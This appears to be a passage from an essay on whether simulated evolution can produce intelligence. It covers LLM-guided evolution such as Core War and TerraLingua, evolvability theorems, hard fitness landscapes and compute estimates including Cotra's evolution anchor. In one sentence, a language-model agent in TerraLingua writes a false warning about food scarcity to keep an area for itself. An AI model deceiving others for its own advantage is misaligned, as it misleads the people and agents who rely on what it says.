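Warriors that the model wrote without evolution beat an average of only 1.7 percent of 294 human-designed warriors. Kumar and colleagues then evolved a separate warrior against each human design, and 96.3 percent of the human designs lost to or tied with at least one evolved warrior. Eight unevolved warriors had between them beaten 22.1 percent, but the comparison is unequal because the evolved set came from 294 runs of 1,000 rounds each. On average, a single evolved warrior could beat or tie with only 27.9 percent of the human designs.

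The researchers therefore made each new warrior fight all the previous winners. Over successive rounds, warriors did better against human-designed warriors they had not faced before, and one beat about 80 percent of them. Warriors from separate runs also came to behave more alike, although their code remained as different as before. Within each run, behaviour changed more and more slowly, partly because the latest winner made up a shrinking share of the opponents, only one in twenty by the twentieth round. Competition had produced more general fighters, but the trend was towards one good way to fight instead of a growing variety.

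### A world with intelligent inhabitants

*TerraLingua* (2026), from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin, starts with agents that can already plan and talk, abilities that the builders of earlier artificial worlds hoped would evolve. Each agent uses a language model to choose its actions. Agents gather food, send messages, give or steal energy, reproduce, and die after at most 100 steps. They can also leave texts, called artifacts, which later agents can read and change. Offspring inherit slightly altered personality traits, such as openness and dominance.

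The researchers made five runs under each of several conditions. Every run began with 20 agents and lasted 3,000 steps unless the population died out:

| Condition | Average length of run (steps) | Texts per agent |
|---|---|---|
| Standard: scarce food, minimal guidance | 1,671 | 5.31 |
| Agents cannot read existing texts | 2,251 | 3.29 |
| No guidance beyond the rules of the world | 1,590 | 2.33 |
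| Agents encouraged to be creative | 108 | 9.62 |
| Agents shown the last 20 steps instead of one | 755 | 2.84 |
| Plentiful food, and the last 20 steps shown | 419 | 3.70 |

Agents encouraged to be creative wrote a lot but neglected food and reproduction, and their populations soon died out. Under standard conditions, some texts built on earlier ones. In one case, notes about first meetings led to proposals for cooperation, then to rules for sharing energy, and finally to a plan that included information from food maps. One agent wrote a false warning that food was scarce in the south, to keep the area for itself.

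This behaviour is much richer than that of the agents in PolyWorld or JaxLife, but very little of it evolved. The language model already contained human ideas about rules, plans and deception. Its weights stayed fixed, and inheritance changed only the personality traits. The agents' intelligence was evidently not enough to keep their populations alive. Written culture did not clearly help either, since the populations that could not read any texts lasted longest. The researchers suggest that having less to read made the agents' decisions easier.

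### Borrowed knowledge

These systems do not show that blind evolution could find intelligence, because their mutations come from models that learned from text written by humans, whom evolution had already made intelligent.

The results are still more than copies of human work. The 48-step multiplication method was new, and the Core War results show that repeated testing can take a model well beyond its first attempt. But the success of Gideoni and colleagues' simple methods suggests that the model often contributes more than selection. Kumar and colleagues note that their Core War system could also run on random mutations, but they expect the search would be far less efficient because most random changes produce programs that do not work.

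These results support the view that poor variation was one obstacle for simulated evolution, since better mutations led to useful programs after thousands of attempts instead of millions. Intelligence evolved in nature without a language model, so informed mutations cannot be necessary for it. But the way genes build bodies may have been a weaker substitute, because matching parts grow from shared instructions, as they did in Sims's creatures. If digital organisms lack a comparable way to turn random changes into workable ones, adding computation would be an inefficient way to compensate.

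Better mutations did not remove the other obstacle, the shortage of new problems. AlphaEvolve's users still write the fitness function, and the Darwin Gödel Machine's agents take the same coding tests throughout. Improvement slowed or stopped in most of these systems, and the one that was still improving had run for only 80 rounds. These systems have produced far more useful programs than earlier simulated evolution did, but they have not changed its record of failing to produce open-ended intelligence.

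An experiment without human knowledge would have to start with an untrained mutation model and train it only on programs that had evolved in the same world. If the model's mutations improved as the programs did, evolution would have produced the knowledge that these systems get from people.

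## What theory says about how hard the search is

Experiments can show that a search has stalled, but not whether a longer one would have succeeded. Mathematicians and computer scientists have studied how the number of attempts needed grows with the size of the target. Their theorems hold for runs of any length, but apply to nature or a simulation only if it meets their assumptions.

### Exponential and polynomial search

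Suppose an ability depends on a row of on/off switches in an organism's genes, and only one setting of all the switches produces it. If partly correct settings are worth nothing, evolution can only try settings at random, and with *n* switches it needs 2^*n* tries on average. If every correct switch brings a small advantage, evolution can flip one random switch at a time and keep the improvements. Even if every switch starts out wrong, it then needs only *n* × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*) tries on average:

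| Switches | Tries if only the full setting counts | Tries if every correct switch counts |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1,024 | 29 |
| 20 | about 1 million | 72 |
| 40 | about 1.1 trillion | 171 |
| 100 | about 1.3 × 10^30 | 519 |

Random guessing takes exponential time, because each extra switch doubles the number of tries. Keeping improvements takes polynomial time, because the number of tries never exceeds *n*^2, a fixed power of *n*.

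Computer scientists usually treat polynomial searches as feasible and exponential ones as hopeless. But these terms describe how the number of tries grows with the size of the problem, *n*, and they can mislead at any particular size. When *n* = 1,000, an exponential search that takes 1.01^*n* tries needs only about 21,000, while a polynomial search that takes *n*^10 tries needs 10^30.

### Finding a new gene

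Chatterjee, Pavlogiannis and colleagues asked in *The Time Scale of Evolutionary Innovation* (2014) how long a population needs to find a gene with a new function. A gene is a sequence of four kinds of chemical letters, averaging about 1,000 letters in bacteria and about 3,000 in humans. In the basic model, the target is one ideal sequence plus all the sequences similar enough to it to work. Selection does not favor any sequence outside the target over another, so the population drifts at random until it reaches the target.

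Drift usually carries a gene away from the target. Suppose 50 of a gene's 100 letters match the sequence at the target's centre. The next mutation has a one in two chance of spoiling a correct letter but only a one in six chance of fixing a wrong one, because half of mutations hit a wrong letter and only one of the three possible replacements is right. The two chances are equal only when three quarters of the letters are wrong, as they are in a typical random sequence. If the target does not extend that far from its centre, the expected search time grows exponentially with the length of the gene.

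Starting a few mutations away from the target does not change this, because a population that misses it early tends to drift away. Chatterjee and colleagues also prove that a polynomial number of independent populations starting far from the target will almost certainly fail to find it in polynomial time. Mixing genes from two parents speeds up the search by at most a factor proportional to gene length. Even many randomly scattered targets, each surrounded by a slope that selection can follow, may not be enough. Bacteria dividing every 20 minutes would have had fewer than 10^14 generations in the 3.5 billion years of life on Earth.

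Chatterjee and colleagues instead propose a "regeneration process". Cells sometimes duplicate a gene by accident, and the spare copy may be only a few mutations away from a useful new function. Suppose the copy has 1,000 letters and needs two particular changes. Of the 3,000 possible single-letter mutations, two are helpful at first and one after that, so the chance that the next two mutations are the right ones is 2/3,000 × 1/3,000, or one in 4.5 million. Most copies will accumulate other mutations instead, but if duplication keeps supplying new ones, one of them will probably succeed. For a gene twice as long, the odds are only four times worse, so the search time grows polynomially with gene length, even without help from selection.

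The exponential result depends mostly on the fitness landscape being flat around the target, much as it was when Avida rewarded only EQU. The result makes it very unlikely that the genes behind brains on Earth each arose by a long random search, and suggests that evolution had gradual fitness gains to follow or useful parts to modify. For simulations, it suggests that many separate runs are a poor substitute for a supply of working parts that programs can duplicate and alter. A digital organism of 50 instructions has few such parts.

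### Evolution as a restricted kind of learning

Drift makes no use of selection, so the next question is what selection can achieve when it has something to work with. Valiant (2009), in *Evolvability*, treated evolution as a kind of learning from examples. An organism faces *n* conditions, each either present (+1) or absent (−1), such as whether a cell is producing a certain protein. For each combination *x* of conditions there is a best response, *f*(*x*), which is also +1 or −1. The organism's actual response is *r*(*x*), and *D*(*x*) is the probability that the combination occurs. Its performance is

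Perf = Σ *f*(*x*) *r*(*x*) *D*(*x*)

An organism that responds correctly 90 percent of the time scores 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8. One generation then works as follows:

1. The organism produces a limited number of mutants.
2. Each mutant goes through a limited number of experiences, which give an estimate of its performance.
3. A mutant counts as beneficial if it beats the current organism by a set margin, and as neutral if it is within that margin.
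4. A beneficial mutant takes over if there is one. Otherwise a neutral one does, or the organism stays as it is.

A class of functions is evolvable if this process gets close to a perfect score for every function in the class, from any starting point, using a polynomial number of mutants, experiences and generations. The process uses only each organism's overall score, not information about which experiences it got wrong.

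Valiant proved that evolution can find rules of the form "respond only if all of these conditions are present", provided that all combinations of conditions are equally likely. Suppose the right rule requires conditions 1, 2 and 3. An organism that always responds is wrong in 7/8 of cases. If it evolves to require condition 4, it is wrong in only 1/2 of cases, even though condition 4 is irrelevant. Swapping condition 4 for condition 1 reduces the error rate to 3/8, adding condition 2 reduces it to 1/8, and adding condition 3 makes the rule perfect. Each step improves accuracy enough for selection to favor it.

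Parity functions cannot evolve efficiently in this model. An example is "respond if an odd number of conditions 1, 2 and 3 are present". If that is the target, every other parity function, such as the one that uses only conditions 1 and 2, is right exactly half the time, no better than a coin toss. With 30 conditions there are about a billion parity functions, and any way of responding has a correlation above 0.1 with fewer than 100 of them. Valiant proved, without relying on unproven assumptions, that the number of generations or the size of the population must grow exponentially with the number of conditions.

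The kind of feedback also matters. Feldman (2011), in *Distribution-Independent Evolvability of Linear Threshold Functions*, showed that when responses are simply right or wrong, even the "all of these conditions" rules are not evolvable if the process has to work whatever the probabilities of the conditions. Because genes can produce intermediate amounts of a protein, Feldman then let responses vary between −1 and 1 and penalized the square of the error. With this feedback, evolution can find any rule that adds up weighted conditions and compares the total with a threshold, as a simple artificial neuron does, provided the total is never too close to the threshold. The mutations only have to add a small multiple of one condition to the response, and performance never has to fall along the way.

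Valiant thinks evolution consists of many stages, in which the environment and the results of earlier stages bring new targets within reach. His theory describes only a single stage, so it cannot show whether a series of reachable targets led to human brains. *Evolvability* does offer a way around some of the limits it describes. A learner that can examine individual examples can easily learn parity, because each example gives an equation about which conditions matter. An animal that learns could therefore acquire abilities during its life that selection could never have built in directly. Evolution would still have to produce the learner, and nobody has shown how hard that is in Valiant's model.

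Feldman's result implies that a simulation that fails under one scoring rule may still succeed under another. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) notes that the theory remains largely unexplored outside formal proofs.

### Landscapes that take too long to climb

Biologists often picture evolution as a climb through a fitness landscape, which assigns a fitness to every possible set of genes. Two sets are neighbours if they differ by one mutation, and a local peak is a set that no single mutation improves. Researchers commonly assumed that a population soon reaches a local peak, and that the hard part is getting from there to a higher one. *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes* (Kaznatcheev, 2013) showed that even the nearest peak can take too long to reach.

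If each of *n* genes has a better and a worse form regardless of the other genes, a population needs at most *n* uphill steps to reach the peak. The search can become hard when genes interact. In the NK model, each gene's contribution to fitness depends on its own form and those of *K* other genes. Kaznatcheev proved that when *K* is 2 or more, some landscapes have starting points from which every uphill path to a peak is exponentially long. Many believe, but nobody has proved, that some problems of this type have no polynomial-time solution. If that is true, no evolutionary process can quickly reach a peak on all such landscapes, even with sexual reproduction, large mutations or some undiscovered mechanism.

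A landscape can be hard to search even if it has only one peak and a short uphill path leads there from everywhere. *Simulating Evolution on Fitness Landscapes represented by Valued Constraint Satisfaction Problems* (Strimbu, 2019) describes one that Kaznatcheev constructed in a 2019 paper. It starts with two genes and a path of two steps, and grows by two genes at a time. The population first climbs the old landscape to its peak. The two new genes then change, which reverses the effect of the old genes, so the population has to climb the old landscape again in the other direction. Adding two genes therefore slightly more than doubles the length of the path. With 20 genes it has 2,046 steps, and with 100 genes about 2.3 × 10^15.

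The final peak differs from the starting point in only two genes. Changing only those two would increase fitness at each step, but a population that always takes the largest available improvement follows a longer path.

Strimbu simulated 200 organisms with 20 genes on this landscape, using random mutations instead of always choosing the best one. On an easy landscape with the same number of genes, the population reached the top after about 750 rounds. On the hard one, it had not reached the top after 3,000 rounds in any of the ten runs that Strimbu averaged. In one typical run, the organisms went from two genes away from the peak to an average of eight away while their fitness was rising. But average fitness passed 80 percent of the maximum within about 600 rounds and 95 percent after roughly 1,500, so a population can get most of the benefit without reaching the peak.

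A fitness landscape can be hard to climb even when its genes interact sparsely. In *All ascents exponential from valued constraint graphs of pathwidth three*, Kaznatcheev and Volgering (2026) constructed a landscape where the genes fit into a chain of overlapping groups of at most four and interact only within those groups. From a certain starting point, the length of every uphill path still grows exponentially with the number of genes. If the interactions form a tree, with no loops, no uphill path is longer than *n*(*n* + 1)/2 steps for *n* genes, or 210 steps for 20 genes. They also point out that when interactions are this sparse, algorithms that do not climb step by step can find the highest peak efficiently. An engineer who knew how the parts interacted could therefore solve some problems that natural selection could not solve in a reasonable time.

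These worst-case theorems prove that hard fitness landscapes exist, but not that intelligence evolved on one. Measurements cannot yet settle whether it did, because a landscape's difficulty depends on how many genes interact. When Kaznatcheev reviewed the evidence in 2013, half of the twelve studies that had mapped real landscapes covered only four or five genes, and the largest complete map covered six. Evolution also need not reach a fitness peak to produce intelligence, since an animal partway up can already be clever, and human brains could still have room for improvement.

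Kaznatcheev sees hard landscapes as a source of open-ended evolution, since a population that never reaches a peak can always improve. The University of Oxford's *New research using theoretical computer science to understand evolution* says that the 2019 paper predicts a slow weakening of selection, which fits long-term experiments. A hard landscape could explain why the bacteria in Lenski's flasks are still adapting to an unchanging environment. But a population can climb for an exponentially long time by changing the same 20 genes back and forth, so a simulation with a hard landscape would avoid one kind of plateau but might not produce any new ability.

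### Simple models that keep improving

The long climbs in these proofs occur on landscapes that mathematicians designed to be difficult. In 2024 Stephen Wolfram, a physicist and software developer, tried ordinary simple rules instead. His model, described in the Wolfram Institute's *Why Does Biological Evolution Work?*, starts with a single coloured cell and builds a pattern row by row. A rule with 26 changeable entries gives each cell one of three colours, based on the colours of the three nearest cells in the row above.

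Fitness is the number of rows before the pattern dies out. Evolution starts from a rule whose pattern dies immediately. Each mutation changes one entry in the rule, and the program keeps the change unless the pattern dies sooner or never dies. There are about 2.5 trillion possible rules, but this procedure routinely found elaborate patterns, including ones that lasted 107, 162 and 723 rows. The 100 runs had long plateaus, but none appeared permanently stuck. Many mutations did not change fitness, but they were essential because they accumulated until one more change produced a longer-lived pattern.

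Wolfram could check every rule in a smaller family of 524,288 symmetrical two-colour rules. These produced 77 different patterns that died out, and evolution from the simplest rule could reach all but two of them, though one run took 169 mutations to reach a pattern that was only nine mutations away.

The model shows that blind mutation and simple selection do not always get trapped. As in PolyWorld, a plateau can end without anyone adding a mechanism, which gives some support to the scale reading. But the problem is fairly easy because every extra row counts as progress. A rule with 26 entries is also far too small to show how search time grows with length. And the patterns do not have to respond to anything, so a complicated one is no closer to intelligence than a simple one.

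Wolfram (2026), in *Endless Forms Most Beautiful and Most Wonderful*, argues that such models make the endless variety of biological forms seem inevitable. Besides selection, the argument relies on what Wolfram calls computational irreducibility, meaning that even simple rules often behave in ways nobody can predict without running them. Evolution then gets complicated behaviour easily and only has to select from it. If the same is true of living things, elaborate bodies may have been easy to evolve. But a brain also has to make its owner do the right thing in a changing world, which is a much narrower requirement than surviving for a long but finite number of rows in the models.

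### Uses that nobody can list

Kauffman's view that artificial life cannot achieve open-ended evolution is part of a more general argument about the limits of algorithms. Roli, Jaeger and Kauffman (2022), in *How Organisms Come to Know the World*, base this on affordances, the opportunities that things offer to an organism. A stone can be a hammer, a weight, a shelter for an insect or part of a wall, and further uses depend on who finds it and what they need. The argument goes roughly as follows:

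1. Nobody can list in advance all the uses that organisms might find for things.
2. An algorithm can deal only with possibilities that somebody has defined beforehand.
3. Therefore no algorithm can find genuinely new uses, although organisms can.
4. Open-ended evolution depends on finding such uses, so it requires organisms that act for themselves.

Roli and colleagues conclude that present approaches to AI, which rely on algorithms, cannot produce true general intelligence either.

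The first step is plausible, but the second is doubtful, because a program can define a few rules without defining everything that follows from them. Ray did not list the uses of a copy procedure in Tierra, yet parasites evolved that used their neighbours' copy procedures. Roli and colleagues could answer that this was not new in their sense, because Ray had fixed the instructions and the memory beforehand. But the laws of physics were also fixed before feathers evolved. If a computer could simulate those laws in enough detail, the simulated animals should find new uses for their feathers too.

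A critic who rejects this has to hold either that no computer could simulate the relevant physics or that simulated organisms would lack something essential. *Naturalizing relevance realization* argues that no algorithm can completely capture how an organism picks out what matters to it, and emphasises that living things have goals of their own because of how they are organised. Digital organisms that must copy themselves to persist also have something like a stake in what happens, though whether this counts as a goal is debatable.

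Another part of the argument is that machines' actions do not arise from the history of their internal organisation. A participant in *Thoughts on paper How Organisms Come to Know the World*, a LessWrong forum discussion, replies that trained language models do carry such a history in their weights, and suggests that the phrase is just an obscure way of saying "memory". This answers the claim about history but not the one about goals.

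If the objection is right, failed simulations are no evidence of how hard intelligence was to evolve on Earth, because they would have failed even if the natural route was easy. This would be an extreme version of the missing-ingredient reading, since no programmer could ever supply the ingredient. A weaker version of the objection is more convincing. Objects in most simulated worlds have so few properties that they have hardly any unexpected uses to find, and better physics could change that.

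### Undecidability

Another line of theory connects open-ended evolution with undecidable questions, which no algorithm can answer correctly in every case. The standard example is the halting problem, the question of whether a given program will eventually stop. López-Díaz, Rivera Torres and colleagues (2025), in *Characterizing Open-Ended Evolution Through Undecidability Mechanisms in Random Boolean Networks*, cite proofs that certain systems can be open-ended only if some questions about their future are undecidable. In these systems, each state determines the next, there are infinitely many possible states, and no state repeats.

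Unlike Roli and colleagues' argument, this does not rule out simulation, because simple programs can have undecidable futures. It also does not make open-endedness likely. JaxLife's robots could in principle do any computation, which would make their long-term behaviour undecidable if memory were unlimited, but its agents got no further than simple farming. A real computer has finite memory, so a deterministic program running without outside input must eventually repeat itself. But even with only 100 on/off units, this could take up to 2^100 steps, so the limit hardly matters in practice.

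López-Díaz and colleagues tested related ideas on random Boolean networks, which researchers often use as simple models of how genes switch each other on and off. Each network had 100 nodes, and each node's next state depended on a few others. The team ran 1,000 networks at each level of connectivity for a million steps. Their measure, Ω, is high when a network keeps moving between several long-lasting cycles of activity. It approaches zero when a network settles into a single cycle or produces only noise.

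Ordinary networks settled down, so their Ω fell towards zero. Randomly changing the rules at each step did little better, because it destroyed the cycles. Switching occasionally between several fixed sets of rules worked best in sparsely connected networks whose nodes all updated together. This advantage almost disappeared when nodes updated at random times and differed more in their number of connections. Under those conditions, rules that allowed or blocked a node's activity depending on the states of other nodes worked best at high connectivity.

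The results suggest that structured change sustains variety better than plain noise, which modestly supports the missing-ingredient reading. They are weak evidence about undecidability, since the networks were finite and the researchers added randomness to them. Nothing in the networks reproduced or competed, and the number of nodes never changed, so they could not evolve the equivalent of a new gene or sense organ.

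## How much computation nature used and simulations have used

The theorems leave open how long evolution takes to produce intelligence. Some researchers have estimated how much computation evolution involved and compared it with what computers can do. Their unit is the FLOP, or floating-point operation, which is a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. FLOP measures a total amount of computation, while FLOP per second measures a rate. Many writers abbreviate the rate to "FLOPS", which is easy to confuse with the total.

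### A billion years of neurons

Shulman and Bostrom asked how fast a computer would have to be to repeat the evolution of nervous systems within a year. They counted neurons instead of organisms because testing candidates usually takes most of the computation in artificial evolution, and a test of intelligence probably has to simulate a brain as it develops and learns.

About 10^19 insects are alive at any time. If each had 100,000 neurons, like a fruit fly, they would have 10^24 in total. This estimate is deliberately high, since many small insects have only a few thousand neurons. Shulman and Bostrom multiplied it by ten to cover all other animals, which gives 10^25 neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than ten million people, with fewer than 10^18 neurons in all.

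The cost of simulating a neuron depends on how much detail the simulation needs:

| Model of a neuron | FLOP per second for one neuron | FLOP per second for 10^25 neurons | The same, with a billion years squeezed into one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole groups of neurons simulated together | 1 to 10 | 10^25 to 10^26 | 10^34 to 10^35 |
| Very simple single neurons | 1,000 | 10^28 | 10^37 |
| Realistic electrical behaviour | 1.2 million | 10^31 | 10^40 |
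| Neurons divided into many compartments | 10^9 to 10^10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 10^43 to 10^44 |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP per second. The upper figure agrees with the table, but their own inputs give a lower figure of 10^34, a thousand times what they state. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so a computer running at 10^34 to 10^44 FLOP per second for a year would perform roughly 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^51 FLOP in total. A slower computer could do the same amount of computation over a longer time.

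The fastest supercomputer when they wrote could do 10^16 FLOP per second, and ordinary computers were becoming ten times faster about every 6.7 years. If supercomputers improved at that rate for a century, they would become about 10^15 times faster and reach about 10^31 FLOP per second, which is a thousandth of the corrected lower figure.

### The evolution anchor

In a 2020 report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, Ajeya Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train an AI that changed the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. One of the report's six methods, the evolution anchor, assumes that human designs and training methods are about as efficient as natural selection. It therefore uses the computation done by all nervous systems in evolutionary history. As Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, explain, Cotra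 multiplied three rough figures:

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second for each animal = 10^41 FLOP

The first neurons probably appeared about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which Cotra rounded down. The typical animal in this calculation is a nematode, a tiny worm. Estimates of the number of nematodes alive today range from 10^20 to 10^22.

Multiplying the three figures together can hide how much of this is guesswork. Published estimates of how much computation a human brain does range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21 FLOP per second, so the highest is seven billion times the lowest. Cotra gave the evolution anchor a weight of only 10 percent in the final forecast, and many readers use the anchor only as an upper limit.

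In Cotra's estimate, animals together do 10^25 FLOP per second. Shulman and Bostrom estimate that there are 10^25 neurons, which would give the same total if simulating each neuron took only one FLOP per second. Even very simple models of single neurons take a thousand times as much, which would raise the total to 10^28. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how much detail a simulated neuron is assumed to need.

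### The gap between nature and simulations

The ocean world of Bejjani and colleagues, where agents foraged and could attack one another, had some of the largest populations of any simulation with evolving neural networks. On the biggest grid, an average of 63,198 sighted agents were alive at a time. Each had a network of 22,529 weights. Using a weight takes about two operations, one multiplication and one addition, so choosing an action took an agent about 45,000 FLOP. These runs lasted 1.7 million steps, which gives

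63,198 × 22,529 × 2 × 1,700,000 ≈ 5 × 10^15 FLOP

The full two million steps that the researchers had planned would have taken about 6 × 10^15. Cotra's figure is some 25 orders of magnitude larger. If one step counts as a second of an animal's life, the gap divides up as follows:

| | Nature, in Cotra's estimate | One ocean run | Nature divided by the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals or agents alive at a time | 10^21 | 63,198 | 1.6 × 10^16 |
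| Seconds or steps | 10^16 | 1.7 million | 6 × 10^9 |
| FLOP for each animal per second, or agent per step | 10^4 | 45,000 | 0.2 |
| Total FLOP | 10^41 | 5 × 10^15 | 2 × 10^25 |

An agent did more computation per step than Cotra's worm does per second, so if a step counts as a second, the whole gap comes from the number of animals and the length of time. If a step counted as a minute, the total gap would stay the same, but time would account for less of it and the computation each animal does would account for more.

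These figures cover only the agents' networks, but the program also had to move water, grow food and work out what each agent could see. The running time gives an upper limit on the total. Bejjani and colleagues' largest beach runs took about ten hours on one Nvidia H100 chip, and a full ocean run would have taken about 14. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, the chip can do at most 1.979 × 10^15 operations per second on 8-bit numbers, or about 7 × 10^19 operations in ten hours and 10^20 in 14. The real totals must be lower, because the agents' weights were 16-bit numbers, which the chip processes more slowly, and programs rarely keep a chip fully busy. Even the limit of 10^20 is 21 orders of magnitude below Cotra's figure.

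Other ambitious experiments used a similar amount of computation. Enhanced POET ran for about 12 days on 750 processor cores. If each core did 10^11 FLOP per second, which is a generous estimate, a run took about 8 × 10^19 FLOP. A million such runs would take only about 10^26 FLOP.

Companies already use more than that to train a single AI model. Epoch AI, which tracks AI development, lists Grok 4 as the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, quotes newer figures from the New York Times that put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at nearly 10^27. At the rate Cotra estimates for animals, evolution would have used 10^27 FLOP in a hundred seconds. Ahuja and Schmidt similarly calculated that GPT-4's training equals about two seconds of evolution. They found it hard to take the anchor seriously when AI had achieved so much with so little computation.

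*backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports that Anthropic says most of the models it released in 2026 used no more than 10^26 FLOP. But these models learned from human writing by gradient descent, so their success does not show that evolution could produce one with as little computation.

Epoch AI also reports that the computation used to train leading language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. At that pace, a training run would reach 10^41 FLOP in about 20 years, but the supply of chips and electricity seems unlikely to keep up.

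### The cost of the environment

Cotra's figure counts only neurons. In 2022 the forecaster Nuño Sempere objected that neurons respond to what an animal senses, so a computer could not repeat their evolution without also simulating the animal's surroundings. When AlphaGo learned by playing against itself, for example, the computer had to keep track of the board as well as run the network. Jennifer Lin raised a similar objection, which Ahuja and Schmidt summarise. Lin added that the simulation would need bodies to connect brains to the world, and would have to search a huge variety of possible brain structures.

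Cotra had already considered how much computation the environment would need in the 2020 report. An AI that learns from text, pictures or video needs hardly any computation for its environment, and Cotra thought some abstract mathematical worlds might also need little, yet be rich enough to produce great intelligence. Cotra was less certain about worlds with complex physics or other creatures, but noted that game-playing agents used roughly as much computation as the games. If that held for evolution, including the environment would only about double the total.

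Video games may be a poor guide, however, because nature's animals were much simpler and far more numerous than modern game-playing agents. In the ocean world, the agents' networks needed about 10^11 FLOP for each second the chip ran, less than a ten-thousandth of what it could do at peak speed. The chip probably spent most of its time updating the world or waiting for data from memory. The published running times do not show how long each of these took, so they cannot settle the dispute, but they show that running the agents need not take up most of the computing time.

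One reader replied to Sempere by calculating how detailed a world the computer could simulate. If it used 4 × 10^24 FLOP per second on the environment, less than half of what the neurons needed, each of the roughly 5 × 10^14 square metres of Earth's surface would get 8 × 10^9 FLOP per second. A plot of ten metres by ten would get nearly 10^12, about as much as a good graphics card can do, and the reader thought this would probably be enough for detailed physics. The computer could also do less work by simulating a smaller planet or leaving out detail where no animals live.

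Whether this is enough depends on which animals need a detailed world. Cotra's 10^21 worms would number about two million per square metre, so each would get only 4,000 FLOP per second for simulating its environment, less than its own nervous system uses. Giving every worm 10^11 FLOP per second, a fifth of what the recommended hardware for the game Minecraft can do, would raise the total over evolutionary history to 10^48 FLOP. The reader thought the worms mattered little and suggested simulating surroundings for ten billion human-sized animals instead, which would give each about 4 × 10^14 FLOP per second.

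Animals, water and air would also keep crossing from one plot to the next, so the computers would constantly have to exchange data, which might make the run much slower even if it added few operations. Living things also process a great deal of information without neurons, for example in their immune systems. If a simulation needed this too, the computation estimated for bodies or surroundings would have to include it.

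Ahuja and Schmidt tried to estimate how much computation simulating the environment would take, but could not improve on Sempere's rough examples. Running the hardware needed for one copy of Minecraft throughout evolutionary history would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and a simulation of the atmosphere would take 4 × 10^29. Both are negligible compared with 10^41, but neither program contains anything like the life on Earth.

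They then looked for the smallest world in which human intelligence could evolve, but could only guess what to leave out. A world that contained only what human senses can detect would leave out microbes, which greatly affected human evolution. A smaller planet would have fewer habitats and fewer mutations. A shorter history could omit long periods when little changed, but nobody knows which periods were unimportant. The more of these guesses an estimate includes, the less it reflects what evolution did.

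### Estimates from energy and atoms

Instead of adding a separate cost for the environment, some critics replaced Cotra's calculation altogether. Ahuja and Schmidt collected their estimates and added two of their own:

| Starting point | Total FLOP |
|---|---|
| Earth's energy, converted as efficiently as a human body | at most 2 × 10^40 |
| Earth's energy, converted as efficiently as a human brain | at most 6 × 10^40 |
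| All nervous systems (Cotra) | 10^41 |
| Earth's energy and the physical limits of computing (Ege Erdil) | 10^45 |
| Every atom in living things and their surroundings (a blogger called Meandering Moose) | 10^60 |

Erdil's calculation uses Landauer's principle, a physical law that sets the least energy needed to erase one bit of information. The limit depends on temperature. At three degrees above absolute zero, roughly the temperature of empty space, it is about 3 × 10^-23 joules. At that limit, Earth's energy budget of 4 × 10^24 joules a year would allow about 10^47 erasures a year.

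Erdil reduced this figure for four reasons. One FLOP probably takes 100 to 1,000 erasures. Real physical systems use 10,000 to 100,000 times as much energy as the limit. Only a thousandth to a hundredth of Earth's energy plays a part in evolution. The absolute temperature of Earth's surface is about a hundred times that of space, so each erasure takes about a hundred times as much energy. This leaves about 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 over a billion years.

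Ahuja and Schmidt used the efficiency of a human body or brain instead of the physical limit. They reasoned that people turn energy into computation more efficiently than the average process on Earth, so the result should still be an upper limit. But their published limits of 2 × 10^40 and 6 × 10^40 FLOP seem too low for this method alone. A body that uses 100 watts to support a brain doing 10^15 FLOP per second gets 10^13 FLOP from each joule. At that rate, a billion years of Earth's energy budget would give about 4 × 10^46 FLOP, so their limits must also depend on other assumptions.

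Another weakness of all the energy estimates, which Ahuja and Schmidt acknowledge, is that a computer may need far more energy to simulate a natural process than the process itself uses. A limit on how much information processing took place on Earth is therefore not a limit on how much a simulation of Earth would need.

The largest estimate is for simulating evolution atom by atom. Meandering Moose took 10^10 people with 10^28 atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, and allowed one FLOP per atom per second. Over 10^16 seconds, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt think one FLOP per atom is far too little, because atoms affect each other, and they consider the factor of a million arbitrary. But the evolution of intelligence surely did not depend on the position of every atom in every body.

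Earth may also have been lucky. If most planets like it never produce intelligence, a computer might have to repeat evolution many times before intelligence appeared. Erdil thought this could multiply the computation required by up to a million. But if the abilities that matter all appeared within the last ten million years, Erdil's reasoning suggests that no such increase is necessary. Both conclusions depend on a particular model of how often unlikely steps occur in evolution.

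### What an engineer could save

An engineer trying to create intelligence would not have to repeat everything nature did. Computers run on electricity, for example, so nobody would have to evolve the chemistry that supplies cells with energy. Shulman and Bostrom also point out that nature keeps producing mutations that have always been fatal. A program could avoid these and use the results of some mutations to predict the effects of similar ones.

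Simulations could also test each animal for less than its full lifetime. If an animal lives for 30 days but a one-minute test shows how well its brain works, simulating only that minute would reduce the computation more than 40,000-fold. But the test would miss anything the animal needs more than a minute to learn, and the point of evolving intelligence is to produce animals that can learn.

Cotra expected smaller populations and more direct tests of ability to reduce the computation further. The number of animals in nature depends on how many the environment can support, which may be far more than an efficient search needs. Luck also has a large effect on which animals reproduce, whereas an engineer could measure the desired ability directly. In Cotra's forecast, the required computation halves every two years as methods improve, until it has fallen from 10^41 to about 10^36 FLOP.

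A simpler environment might save even more computation. Shulman and Bostrom doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence would closely resemble nature. They think abstract problems might favour reasoning more strongly than a realistic landscape, which also selects for fast reflexes and good eyesight. If they are right, evolving intelligence would not require most of the computation needed to simulate Earth.

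Nobody knows how much all this would save. Shulman and Bostrom say that it could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, and the choice makes an enormous difference:

| Saving | FLOP needed, starting from Cotra's 10^41 | Compared with existing runs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10^41 | 100 trillion times the training of GPT-6 Astra |
| 5 orders of magnitude | 10^36 | a billion times the training of GPT-6 Astra |
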